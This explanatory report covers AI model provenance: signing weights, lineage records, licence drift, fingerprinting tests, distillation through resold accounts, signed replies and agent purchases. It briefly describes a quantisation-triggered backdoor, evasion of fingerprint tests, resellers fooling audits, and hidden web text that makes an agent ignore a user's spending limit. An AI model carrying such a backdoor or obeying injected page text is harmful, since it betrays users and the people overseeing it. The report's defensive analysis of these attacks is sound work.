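Suppose a laboratory releases an open-weight language model called Heron. A large model usually comes as many files. To sign it, the laboratory's software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. A downloader's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, which detects any file that is missing or different.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and free tools that work this way. The signature goes in a separate file beside the weights. The laboratory can sign with its own key or with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account the signer has logged in to and records the signature in a public log.

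The downloader still has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor could upload altered weights under a name resembling the laboratory's and add a valid signature made with a different key. A valid signature also does not show that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that has a hidden fault.

### From a laboratory to a hospital

Heron then goes through the same steps as the medical model in the earlier example, plus an exact copy and a merger. One user uploads the copy under a new name. Priya, a doctor who programs, fine-tunes Heron (trains it further) on medical text. Marco merges her version with another descendant of Heron that is good at Spanish, by averaging their weights. Someone else quantises the result, which compresses it by storing each number less precisely, and a company builds that version into a product for hospitals.

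| Step | Laboratory's hash and signature | Licence | Stated parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the laboratory | Both work | The laboratory's choice | None needed |
| Exact copy under a new name | Hash matches; signature works if the copier kept it | Whatever label the copier picks | Blank unless the copier fills it in |
| Fine-tuning | Neither matches | Priya picks the label, but Heron's terms may still bind her | Heron, if Priya names it |
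| Merging | Neither matches | Marco picks the label, but both parents' terms may bind him | Two models, if Marco names both |
| Quantisation | Neither matches | The uploader picks the label | The merged model, if the uploader names it |
| Hospital product | Neither matches, and customers may never see the files | The company's own terms | Only if the company discloses it |

Any change to the weights invalidates the signature, so a failed check can't show whether Priya improved the model or sabotaged it. She, Marco and the others can each sign their own versions, but the hospital supplier would then have a valid signature from the last person in the chain and no link to the laboratory. Each person has to record which model they started from to create that link.

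### Records that name the parent

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with their licences and origins. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the SPDX work aims to represent datasets, models and the relationships between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence obligations. Priya's bill of materials could list Heron, her medical dataset and the terms attached to each. These formats specify what to record, but whoever fills them in needs accurate information.

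C2PA proposes using its signed manifests for models too. The manifest gives the web address and hash of each model file. After fine-tuning, the new manifest lists two "ingredients", the base model and the dataset used to change it. The same applies to an adapter, a small add-on that modifies a model's behaviour and works only with the model it was made for. Developers can also issue a manifest for each version they save during training, so that later releases can be traced to a shared ancestor. C2PA's guidance does not yet cover how to represent several models that work together, and it does not discuss merging or quantisation.

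Sharif (2026) proposes a more ambitious design in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal, has no official standing, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

Sharif proposes a chain of signed records, each containing a hash of the one before, that runs from the training data to the weights, an optional quantised version, the running service and each answer. The quantisation record is the most useful part for Heron's descendants. It gives the hashes of the original and quantised weights, names the conversion tool, and lists how much the numbers in each layer changed. A large change in one layer might reveal tampering. This matters because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision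 and badly once someone quantises it. Sharif cites research in which such attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time.

However, the draft's record for model weights points to the training data but, surprisingly, has no field for a parent model, and the chain has no step for fine-tuning or merging. The draft would suit a company that trains, compresses and runs its own model much better than it would suit Priya and Marco.

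None of these records can prove that a stated parent is the true one. Priya could put Heron's correct hash in a signed manifest even if she had started from a different model, because the laboratory publishes that hash. A bank that names the wrong customer risks a penalty from its supervisor, but Priya has no equivalent supervisor.

### How many models name a parent

The best evidence on how often developers record lineage comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders can fill in an optional field for the base model. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8%. Popular models did better, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lacked it.

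Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, but they can explain very little of the gap, because fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of models on the site by 2025, by Lan and colleagues' count. Existing entries are sometimes wrong because users copy them from other repositories or edit them in ways that break the true lineage.

The more steps a chain has, the more likely it is to have a gap. The hospital supplier can trace its product to Heron only if Priya, Marco and the person who quantised the model each named a parent. If each independently had a 45.7% chance of doing so, the rate for popular models, the full chain would be intact about 10% of the time. Long chains may be fairly uncommon, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

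Many developers leave the structured field for a model's parent empty but describe the parent in the model card, a page of free text about the model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 cases with a known parent. The program read the card without the structured field, and the correct parent was among the models it found named in the text 54.3% of the time. Banks have a similar problem with addresses, which are often present in a message but not in a field that the next bank's software can use.

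Cards also tend to get shorter from one generation to the next. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the cards for derived models contained wording that suggested software had generated them. Generated cards could help record lineage if the software correctly listed the model the user loaded as the parent.

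*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 40.0% of people who publish models and 45.3% of those who use them in software said that undocumented base models were an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups checked base models mainly through metadata and the creator's reputation, and seldom through technical inspection.

### Licences that change along the way

A licence can survive modification better than a signature, at least in law, because its terms do not depend on the exact contents of a file. But each uploader chooses the licence label, and nothing stops Priya from marking her model as free for any use even though Heron's licence forbids some uses.

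Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child model pairs. The licence changed in 14.98% of them, usually to more permissive terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When the licence label on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences that don't forbid those uses.

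More labels change when developers put a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's terms, mostly by replacing them with permissive ones. That figure depends heavily on which rules are used to decide whether licences are compatible. The rate was 3.2% under rules from a European Commission tool and 1.1% under those from an earlier study. The higher figure reflects licences written for AI, which the older rules do not handle well. Courts have not settled how those licences apply, so the figure is not a count of proven violations.

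In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the paths, at least one item had no declared licence. Where every item had a declared licence, permissive licences kept their category from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but each category that imposed real restrictions or obligations was kept less than 7% of the time.

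Their example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model, shows how little a user can learn from a licence label. The model is labelled with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and 1,656 of the applications in the study use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. An application's developer would learn this only by looking up each dataset. For most models they couldn't do so, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face come with a declaration of their training data.

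Even permissive licences have conditions, such as including the licence text and a copyright notice. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 95.8% of 4,077 permissively labelled models lacked the text. Of the applications that used models with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Many developers seem to treat the label as the licence. Hosting sites could easily add the text automatically, but they could not supply a copyright holder's name if the uploader had left it out.

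### Working out the parent from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned model still resembles the original. Researchers have used this resemblance to develop tests for whether one model was derived from another, and these tests don't need the cooperation of whoever did the fine-tuning.

One method is the test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026). Many language models consist of blocks that each make a correction to the data passing through. In a simple block, two grids of weights, W₁ and W₂, produce the correction.

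1. Multiply the grids to get a single square grid, M = W₂W₁, with *d* rows and *d* columns.
2. Remove the part of M that all trained models of this type tend to share. That part is a multiple of the identity grid I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is R = M − (t/*d*)I, where t is the sum of M's diagonal entries.
3. Compare R for each block in one model with R for the matching block in the other, and average the similarities. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.
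4. Call the models related if the score is higher than any score between the reference model and a set of models known to be independent of it.

With *n* independent models in the set, the chance of wrongly flagging another independent model is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so keeping it to 5% takes 19 models. A common way to disguise a copy is to reorder its internal units without changing its behaviour. This confuses simpler comparisons but leaves M the same. However, the test requires both models to have the same number and width of layers. The score also cannot show which model is the parent, so the tester still needs a date or a written record to establish that.

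*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that combines several published methods and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. The tool can recognise many quantised copies. In one check, a compressed version of Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If Marco made his model from 60% of Priya's weights and 40% of the Spanish model's, the merged weights will be close to that mixture throughout, so the tool looks for the proportions that fit best and add up to one. For Monarch-7B, a merge whose creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still flagged the result as ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar. The user must supply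 the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list produces misleading proportions.

### Working out the parent from the answers

If a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders cannot inspect the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares models' outputs instead. The test gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next word. It then checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect model does with several unrelated models.

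*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another way for a developer to test whether a suspect model was derived from the developer's own. Language models remember examples they saw late in training better than earlier ones. A developer who shuffled the training examples and recorded their order can therefore check whether the suspect model's memory of them follows that order. The test doesn't require adding anything to the original model.

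The table compares the reported results. Precision is the share of flagged models that were related, and recall is the share of related models that the test flagged.

| Test | Year | What the tester examines | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) | 2025 | Weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | Found every related pair |
| Nikolić and colleagues | 2025 | Answers | More than 600 models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
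| Bin Adil and Aamir | 2026 | A sample of the weights | 13 models with a known parent, 107 unrelated pairs | Found all 13 parents, no false alarms |
| Thakur and Khoury | 2026 | Weights | 10 public models compared with Llama 2 | Classified all 10 correctly |

The perfect scores come from small samples. A test with no false alarms in 107 attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. On a site with 2.75 million repositories, wrongly flagging 1% would mean about 27,500 false accusations. Precision would also fall if a site screened mostly unrelated models, because there would be fewer correct matches relative to false ones.

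Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether models were related by comparing the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that different services reported for the same prompts. The method correctly classified all 12 pairs of models used to develop it, but it did worse on 12 new pairs. Six of those gave too little data to use, and the method found only two of the four related pairs among the other six.

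Evasion is also a problem. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's parent, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. For now, these tests are best suited to checking for ordinary mistakes and gathering evidence in a dispute, and a site should not remove a model based on one score.

### Influences that leave no trace in the weights

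A developer can also train a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may behave much like the old one, but its weights are not copied from the old model, so tests that compare weights will not show that the two are related.

Models now help to build other models in many ways besides distillation, such as writing training examples, filtering web pages, reading scanned documents and grading answers. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace these dependencies through papers, code and model cards for four well-documented releases. They confirmed 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, a filter used to select training data for the language model SmolLM3 was trained on the output of a Llama model, which has its own licence terms.

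The developers had not known about some of these links. Priya could therefore fill in every field honestly and still omit an important ancestor, because the person who made her medical dataset didn't say which model had written part of it. Adhikesaven and colleagues regard their own count as a minimum, since they could find only what someone had published.

Most purposes would not require tracing every influence on a model. A licence check might need to include the models that generated training data, while a search for a security fault could often begin with the models that supplied weights. A useful standard would record these relationships separately. *Model Maps* (2026) moves toward this with a framework for documenting a model's ancestry, applied by hand to 15 model families. Manual documentation could cover major releases but not millions of repositories.

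### Undisclosed and disputed parents

Without reliable records, people have depended on volunteers to work out where a model came from. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, a project called Llama3-V turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Three months later, people compared the weights of Reflection-70B, a model marketed as a breakthrough, and found that they did not support its developer's claims.

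A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 was harder to settle. An anonymous group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of Huawei's model and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's code repository went offline.

The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show how Huawei had trained its model. People argued about it for days before they saw the range for unrelated models, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Outsiders had only the weights and a denial, whereas a financial supervisor in a similar position could demand the firm's records.

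The parent's identity matters more when governments want to restrict models by country of origin. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk, said that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

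A contractor could follow such a rule only if it knew the ancestry of every model it used, including those inside products it had bought. The rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. An American company might have retrained a Chinese model extensively, merged it with several others, or used it only to write training examples. Testing the weights could help identify the first two cases but not the third.

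### Registries and duties on hosts

A public register could give Heron a permanent entry that later records point to. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to register the most capable models before releasing them. Each entry would describe the developer, the model's size, the origin of its training data and the results of safety tests. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a fine based on their turnover. They would not need the government's approval to release a model.

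The proposal also requires anyone who uses such a model to check that it is on the register, much as a crypto exchange checks another firm before dealing with it. This would put pressure on developers abroad to register if they have customers in the country. But the register is meant for a small number of advanced models, and Priya's model and most others on Hugging Face would probably fall below the threshold. Registering millions of hobby projects would burden their developers and produce many entries that nobody had checked. It would be more practical to register the major base models and require companies that sell products to say which registered model, if any, the model in their product descends from.

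An alternative is to map model lineage without waiting for developers to report it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a graph with arrows from each model to its descendants, in which software infers missing links. If a dataset proved faulty, people could follow the arrows to every model that had inherited its effects. The atlas could not show private models, and its inferred links would need a warning that they might be wrong.

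Hosting sites are the obvious place to collect lineage information because most open-weight models pass through one. A site could require each uploader to name the parent model, state that there is none, or answer "unknown". It could also automatically copy the parent's licence and signed records into the new repository. California's new duty on hosts, described in the previous section, would not require any of this because it concerns generators that do not mark their output.

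Hosts may soon have a commercial reason to look for related models, which is to save storage space. Lan and colleagues designed a storage system that finds similar blocks of weights and saves only the differences between them. It cut the space needed for 2,890 models sampled from Hugging Face by 70.5%. A host that already compared uploads to save space could ask an uploader about a close match with little extra work. It would have to ask rather than assume that the match was the parent, because the closest match for a block of weights often belongs to a model other than the stated parent.

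### How far the comparison with payments holds

The €5,000 that Maria sends Daniel leaves her account, but when Priya downloads Heron, the laboratory and everyone else who downloaded it still have their copies. The model may have thousands of recipients, including some who will download it years later, so the laboratory cannot look up each one and send it a private message. Any record therefore has to be public and stay with the files.

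Models can also change hands without passing through a regulated firm. Priya could give Marco her model on a memory stick, much as people can send crypto between unhosted wallets. A duty on hosting sites would not cover that copy, and if Marco later uploaded his merged model to a site, its operator would have to rely on what he chose to disclose about the model's origins.

A lineage record can be valuable even when it is added late. If someone finds a fault in Heron two years after its release, a parent field completed that morning will help the hospital supplier. Hugging Face has already organised a volunteer effort to fill in missing entries, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Customers' details have to reach an exchange before or with a payment, so adding them to old payment messages would not bring the same benefit.

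Weights also contain evidence of their own origin. If Marco deletes Heron's name, a test of the weights may recover it, whereas a bank cannot recover a deleted customer name by examining the money, because one euro is the same as another. Signed records and weight tests therefore work well together. The record lists which model came first and who changed it, and the test can show whether that claim is plausible.

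The company that puts the model into a product is the closest counterpart to the recipient's bank. It is identifiable, has customers and often a regulator, and can decide which models to accept. The hospital supplier could ask for a signed record of each step, test the weights against the stated parent, and keep the results in case someone later reports a fault. It cannot make Marco name the models he merged, but it can choose a different model, which is a much milder consequence than a bank refusing someone's payment.

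## API calls: identifying customers, models and agents through resellers

When an app sends a request to an AI model, the model's developer usually knows which business is paying but not which person typed the request. That person has to trust the app to say which model answered. Every reseller in between makes both problems worse. In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through tens of thousands of false accounts, and accused two of them of secretly using Claude to answer their own customers. Developers can check account holders and refuse them service, much as banks can, but no general rule requires a reseller to say who its customers are. Signed replies would show which company vouches for an answer, but they exist only as proposals. Signed purchases by AI agents have more industry support.

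### Where the information stops

Suppose Leila uses an app to translate a letter from her doctor. The app's maker buys access to models through a router, a service that offers many companies' models through a single account. The router sends the letter to a cloud platform, which runs a model that another company developed. The translation comes back by the same route.

| Company | What it knows about the person | What it knows about the model |
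|---|---|---|
| App's maker | Leila's account details | The name the router reports |
| Router | The app's account | Which model it requested |
| Cloud platform | The router's account | Which model it ran |
| Developer | Only what the platform passes on | Which models it supplied to the platform |

Only the company that runs the app knows who Leila is, and the companies between her and the cloud platform don't know first-hand which model ran. Each company knows its direct customer and little beyond that, just as the New York banks that handled cover payments moved money without seeing whose it was.

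If Leila asks an AI agent to buy something for her, the shop needs another kind of record, showing what she allowed the agent to do. That record has to reach the shop even if the shop has never dealt with her or with the agent's maker.

### Checking the account holder

Developers concentrate their checks on whoever opens the account. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to have someone show a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people exploited most often to set up false accounts.

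Both companies provide an optional field in which an app can send a code for each user. In its documentation, OpenAI suggests a hash of the user's name or email address, while Anthropic asks app makers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. If Leila's code appeared on a series of abusive requests, the developer could ask the app's maker to deal with her instead of cutting off the whole app. But the app's maker chooses the code, and the developer cannot tell whether it stands for one person, several people or no real person. A random code protects users better than a hashed email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

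The limits of checking only the account holder became clear on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

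Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset but no coherent legal framework for using that power. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers building on such models, and their customers, to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

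A travel rule could have made the suspension narrower. If every app had already checked its users' nationality and sent a yes or no with each request, Anthropic could have blocked only the people the order covered. But every app that used the models, including Leila's translation app, would have had to inspect its users' passports to prepare for an order that lasted 18 days.

### Copying through false and resold accounts

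Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so customers there buy it from resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered in other countries. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, others in the trade supply the accounts and identities, including account farms, brokers who create fake credentials, and operations that exploit people who provide biometric data.

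Some of the buyers are AI companies that want to train their models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation (see the previous section). Distillation is common and often legitimate, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer tools for it. Anthropic objects to companies that do it secretly, on a large scale and without permission. The table lists its main accusations.

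| Date of accusation | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, for 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, for May to July | More than 151 million | Two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot, for May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |

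The June figures come from a letter described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, which also reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the totals should not be added.

Traffic spread over that many accounts can look ordinary. If all 25,000 accounts in the June letter were active for the full 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer might easily exceed. Moonshot's ten-day episode involved almost 300,000 requests, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit on each account's use would have caught little of this. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar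 prompts.

Resellers also mix customers together. In February, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 false accounts that combined distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The September report described a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of them used it to draft a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Even a perfect check of the account holder would have identified the reseller, not the researcher, as with the offshore firms that posed as individuals at the Estonian exchange.

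Another platform described in the September report served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform reached the models through a service that kept no record of users' prompts, so Anthropic had little to examine when its filters blocked a request. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

These accusations come mostly from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, but others have made similar ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The evidence for large-scale copying is strong, but it is harder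 to establish from the outside how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it.

The agencies also say requests pass through aggregators that automatically obscure user information. Obscuring it helps a company that wants to hide, but it also keeps Leila's details from businesses that don't need them. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see, because each has only some of the information.

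In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, the methods will have protected the models without a general requirement that resellers name their customers. They would not help identify someone who needs only a few answers, such as the person who wrote the grant application.

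### Proposals for customer checks

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer scheme covered customers who rent large amounts of computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar focus. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models.

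The proposal extended the duty to verify customers to resellers, which would also keep the records. The cloud company would be responsible for ensuring that its resellers did both. Resellers would not have to send customers' names with each job, so the arrangement is closer to a bank's supervision of its correspondent banks than to the travel rule.

The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, but the rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025. Even a final version might not have covered Leila's translation, because the rule was aimed at services that let customers run software of their choice, and a request to someone else's model runs software the provider has chosen.

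Anthropic now argues for checks that depend on what the customer wants to do. In its September report, it concludes that filters cannot reliably separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, because the same knowledge can help to design a vaccine or a weapon. It considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer such abilities, with evidence about the person's account and institution and some retention of data. Banks similarly ask for less information about small payments, but request size would be a poor threshold for AI, since a short question can be more dangerous than a long translation.

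### What a signed reply would prove

People who use a model through a reseller can also have trouble finding out which model answered them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and DeepSeek did something similar. One Kimi user exposed passwords and internal code from several major Chinese companies without knowing that the material was going to an American company. Resellers also have an ordinary financial incentive to charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one.

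*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes that the company running a model sign every reply. AIRP stands for Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol. Like Sharif's proposal in the previous section, the document is an individual's Internet-Draft with no official standing. The proposal borrows from the methods email services use to detect forged senders. For Leila's letter, it would work as follows.

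1. The app generates a random number and sends it with the request.
2. The company that runs the model computes a hash of the request it receives.
3. It signs a record containing its own name, the model's name, the time, the random number, the hash and the exact text of the reply. Flores calls the signed record a seal.
4. The router passes the reply and the seal back to the app.
5. The app looks up the company in a public register, which lists its keys and the models it may serve. It also checks a record under the company's own web domain, so that whoever runs the register cannot substitute false keys.
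6. The app checks the signature and compares the random number and the hash with the ones it kept.

The random number stops someone from reusing an old reply, and the hash shows whether the router changed the question. Flores would have the app report such a change without rejecting the reply, because routers often add instructions or safety text for legitimate reasons.

If the app asks for an expensive model and the router uses a cheaper one, the original seal will name the cheaper model. The router cannot forge a different seal without the signing company's secret key, but it can remove the seal, which is how most image credentials disappear. Flores proposes letting companies declare publicly that they sign everything. A reply that arrives without a seal from such a company then fails the check, whereas a photograph without credentials could have lost them for many innocent reasons.

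Long replies usually appear a few words at a time, so the company cannot sign the full text until the reply is finished. It would send a preliminary seal naming the model and the request, then a final seal covering the text. The app could reject an unauthorised model before showing Leila any of the reply. If the connection dropped before the final seal arrived, the app would report the reply as incomplete rather than forged.

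A valid seal does not prove that the named model did the work. If Moonshot had signed Claude's replies as Kimi's, the seals would have been valid, but customers would have held a signed false statement, which is much better evidence in a dispute than a name on a web page. This evidence can weaken over time, because a company may announce that someone stole its key. That invalidates every seal made with the key, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true.

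The draft's two sample formats for streamed replies cover only the text meant for the user, not the instructions a model issues to other software, such as an order to send an email or make a payment. This gap matters for agents because an intermediary could change those instructions without breaking the seal, unless the company adopted a broader format.

Sharif also proposes signing each reply and adding a hash of the model's weights and a link to a record of where the model is running. That record can include a hardware attestation, in which the chip provides evidence of what software is loaded on it. This could make a false model name harder to maintain, though the person checking would have to trust the chip's maker.

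As of August 2026, Flores knew of no company that signed its replies, and the register did not exist. Free software for checking seals was available, along with a mock company to test it against. Crypto exchanges were in a similar position in 2019, but they had a legal duty to pass on customers' details and a reason to build the tools. Companies that run models have no comparable duty.

### Detecting a substituted model

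Without signatures, researchers have to judge a model by its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the paid service and to a trusted copy of the model. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the test checks whether the two distributions of answers differ by more than chance would produce. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed in this way from those of the original weights.

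Such a result does not prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the model to save money, or changed a setting, and still believe it is selling the same model. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but a customer who wants to test a reseller of Claude has to buy a set of answers directly from Anthropic or an authorised platform.

The figures for unofficial resellers are alarming but hard to interpret. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026), an anonymous blog post about a March 2026 audit, reports that 45.83% of providers served fake models. SOCRadar, a security company, says that resellers swap models in nearly half of *calls*, which is a different claim, because a reseller could swap models in one call in a hundred and still count as a dishonest provider. The blog post's 45.83% matches 11 out of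 24, rounded, so it may come from a small number of tests. It is a good reason to distrust cheap unofficial access, but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary customer gets the wrong model.

A reseller that knows about these tests can also cheat by using the real model for prompts that look like an audit and a cheaper one for everything else. A signature on every reply would make this harder.

### One purchase by an agent

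Suppose Leila asks an AI agent to find running shoes for less than €120. The agent visits a shop that gets thousands of automated visitors, some of them trying to copy its prices or test stolen cards. Two systems from 2025 cover different parts of the purchase. Web Bot Auth, which engineers have been developing through the IETF, is a method for signing an agent's web requests. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, adds signed records, called mandates, of what the buyer authorised.

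1. The agent visits the shop, and its operator's software signs the request. The shop finds the operator's public key at a published web address and checks the signature.
2. The agent chooses a pair for €95. The shop signs the basket, which fixes the items and the price.
3. Leila sees the basket on her phone and approves it. Her phone signs the approval with a key stored on the device.
4. The payment company receives a record that links the payment to her approval and shows that an agent took part.

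If Leila wants the agent to buy the shoes while she is asleep, she first signs conditions such as the type of shoe, the most she will pay and an expiry date. The shop and the payment company can then check that the purchase meets them.

| Signature | Who makes it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the web request | The agent's operator | Someone with the operator's key signed the request | Who the user is and what she authorised |
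| On the basket | The shop | The shop offered these items at this price | Whether Leila agreed |
| On the approval or conditions | Leila's device | Someone with her key accepted this basket or these limits | Whether the agent misled her |

The first signature may not cover the body of the request. Web Bot Auth relies on a general standard for signing web messages, in which the signer lists the parts the signature covers. As Flores explains, the body is not one of the available parts, so the signer has to add a hash of the body and sign that. A shop that doesn't check the body against a signed hash could accept a genuine signature on a request whose contents someone had changed.

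Leila's signature also gives her little protection if only a sentence in the agent's instructions enforces her €120 limit, because hidden text on a web page could cause the model to ignore that sentence. Flores and another draft, on agent identity, both put the check in separate software that the model's output cannot alter. In this purchase, that means the payment company should itself compare the price with the signed limit.

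Adoption so far consists mostly of announcements. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025, Visa built a system for shopping agents on the same method in October 2025, and Google introduced AP2 with more than 60 supporting organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A company can support a protocol without using it for many purchases, so the list of supporters is weak evidence of how many payments by agents carry a mandate.

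The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it proposed a project on identity and authorisation for agents and asked for comments on how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to them. Much of what is needed already exists, since businesses have long given software limited permission to act for a person. It is less clear how this should work when Leila's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third. Each agent needs to show that its authority comes from Leila and is no wider than hers.

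Payments by agents are the only case in this section where the travel rule itself may apply, because a bank or crypto firm still has to identify the sender and recipient. MetaComp's proposal to send verified details between agents builds on that duty. A mandate shows the bank whether Leila wanted the shoes, which it can't learn from her identity alone.

### Privacy and exclusion

Sending names with every API call would expose far more than sending them with payments. When Leila pays a clinic, her bank learns only about the payment, but when she asks an app to translate her doctor's letter, the API call contains the letter itself. If the app, the router, the platform and the developer all kept her name with the text, a breach at any of them could reveal her diagnosis. Anthropic found the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of end users in conversations that Chinese companies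 had fed into Claude. Many of these conversations had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

Identity checks may also leave someone without a passport, or from a country the developer does not serve, with no lawful way to use a model that colleagues elsewhere use every day. Strict checks make false identities more valuable, which increases the incentive to exploit people for their documents and faces.

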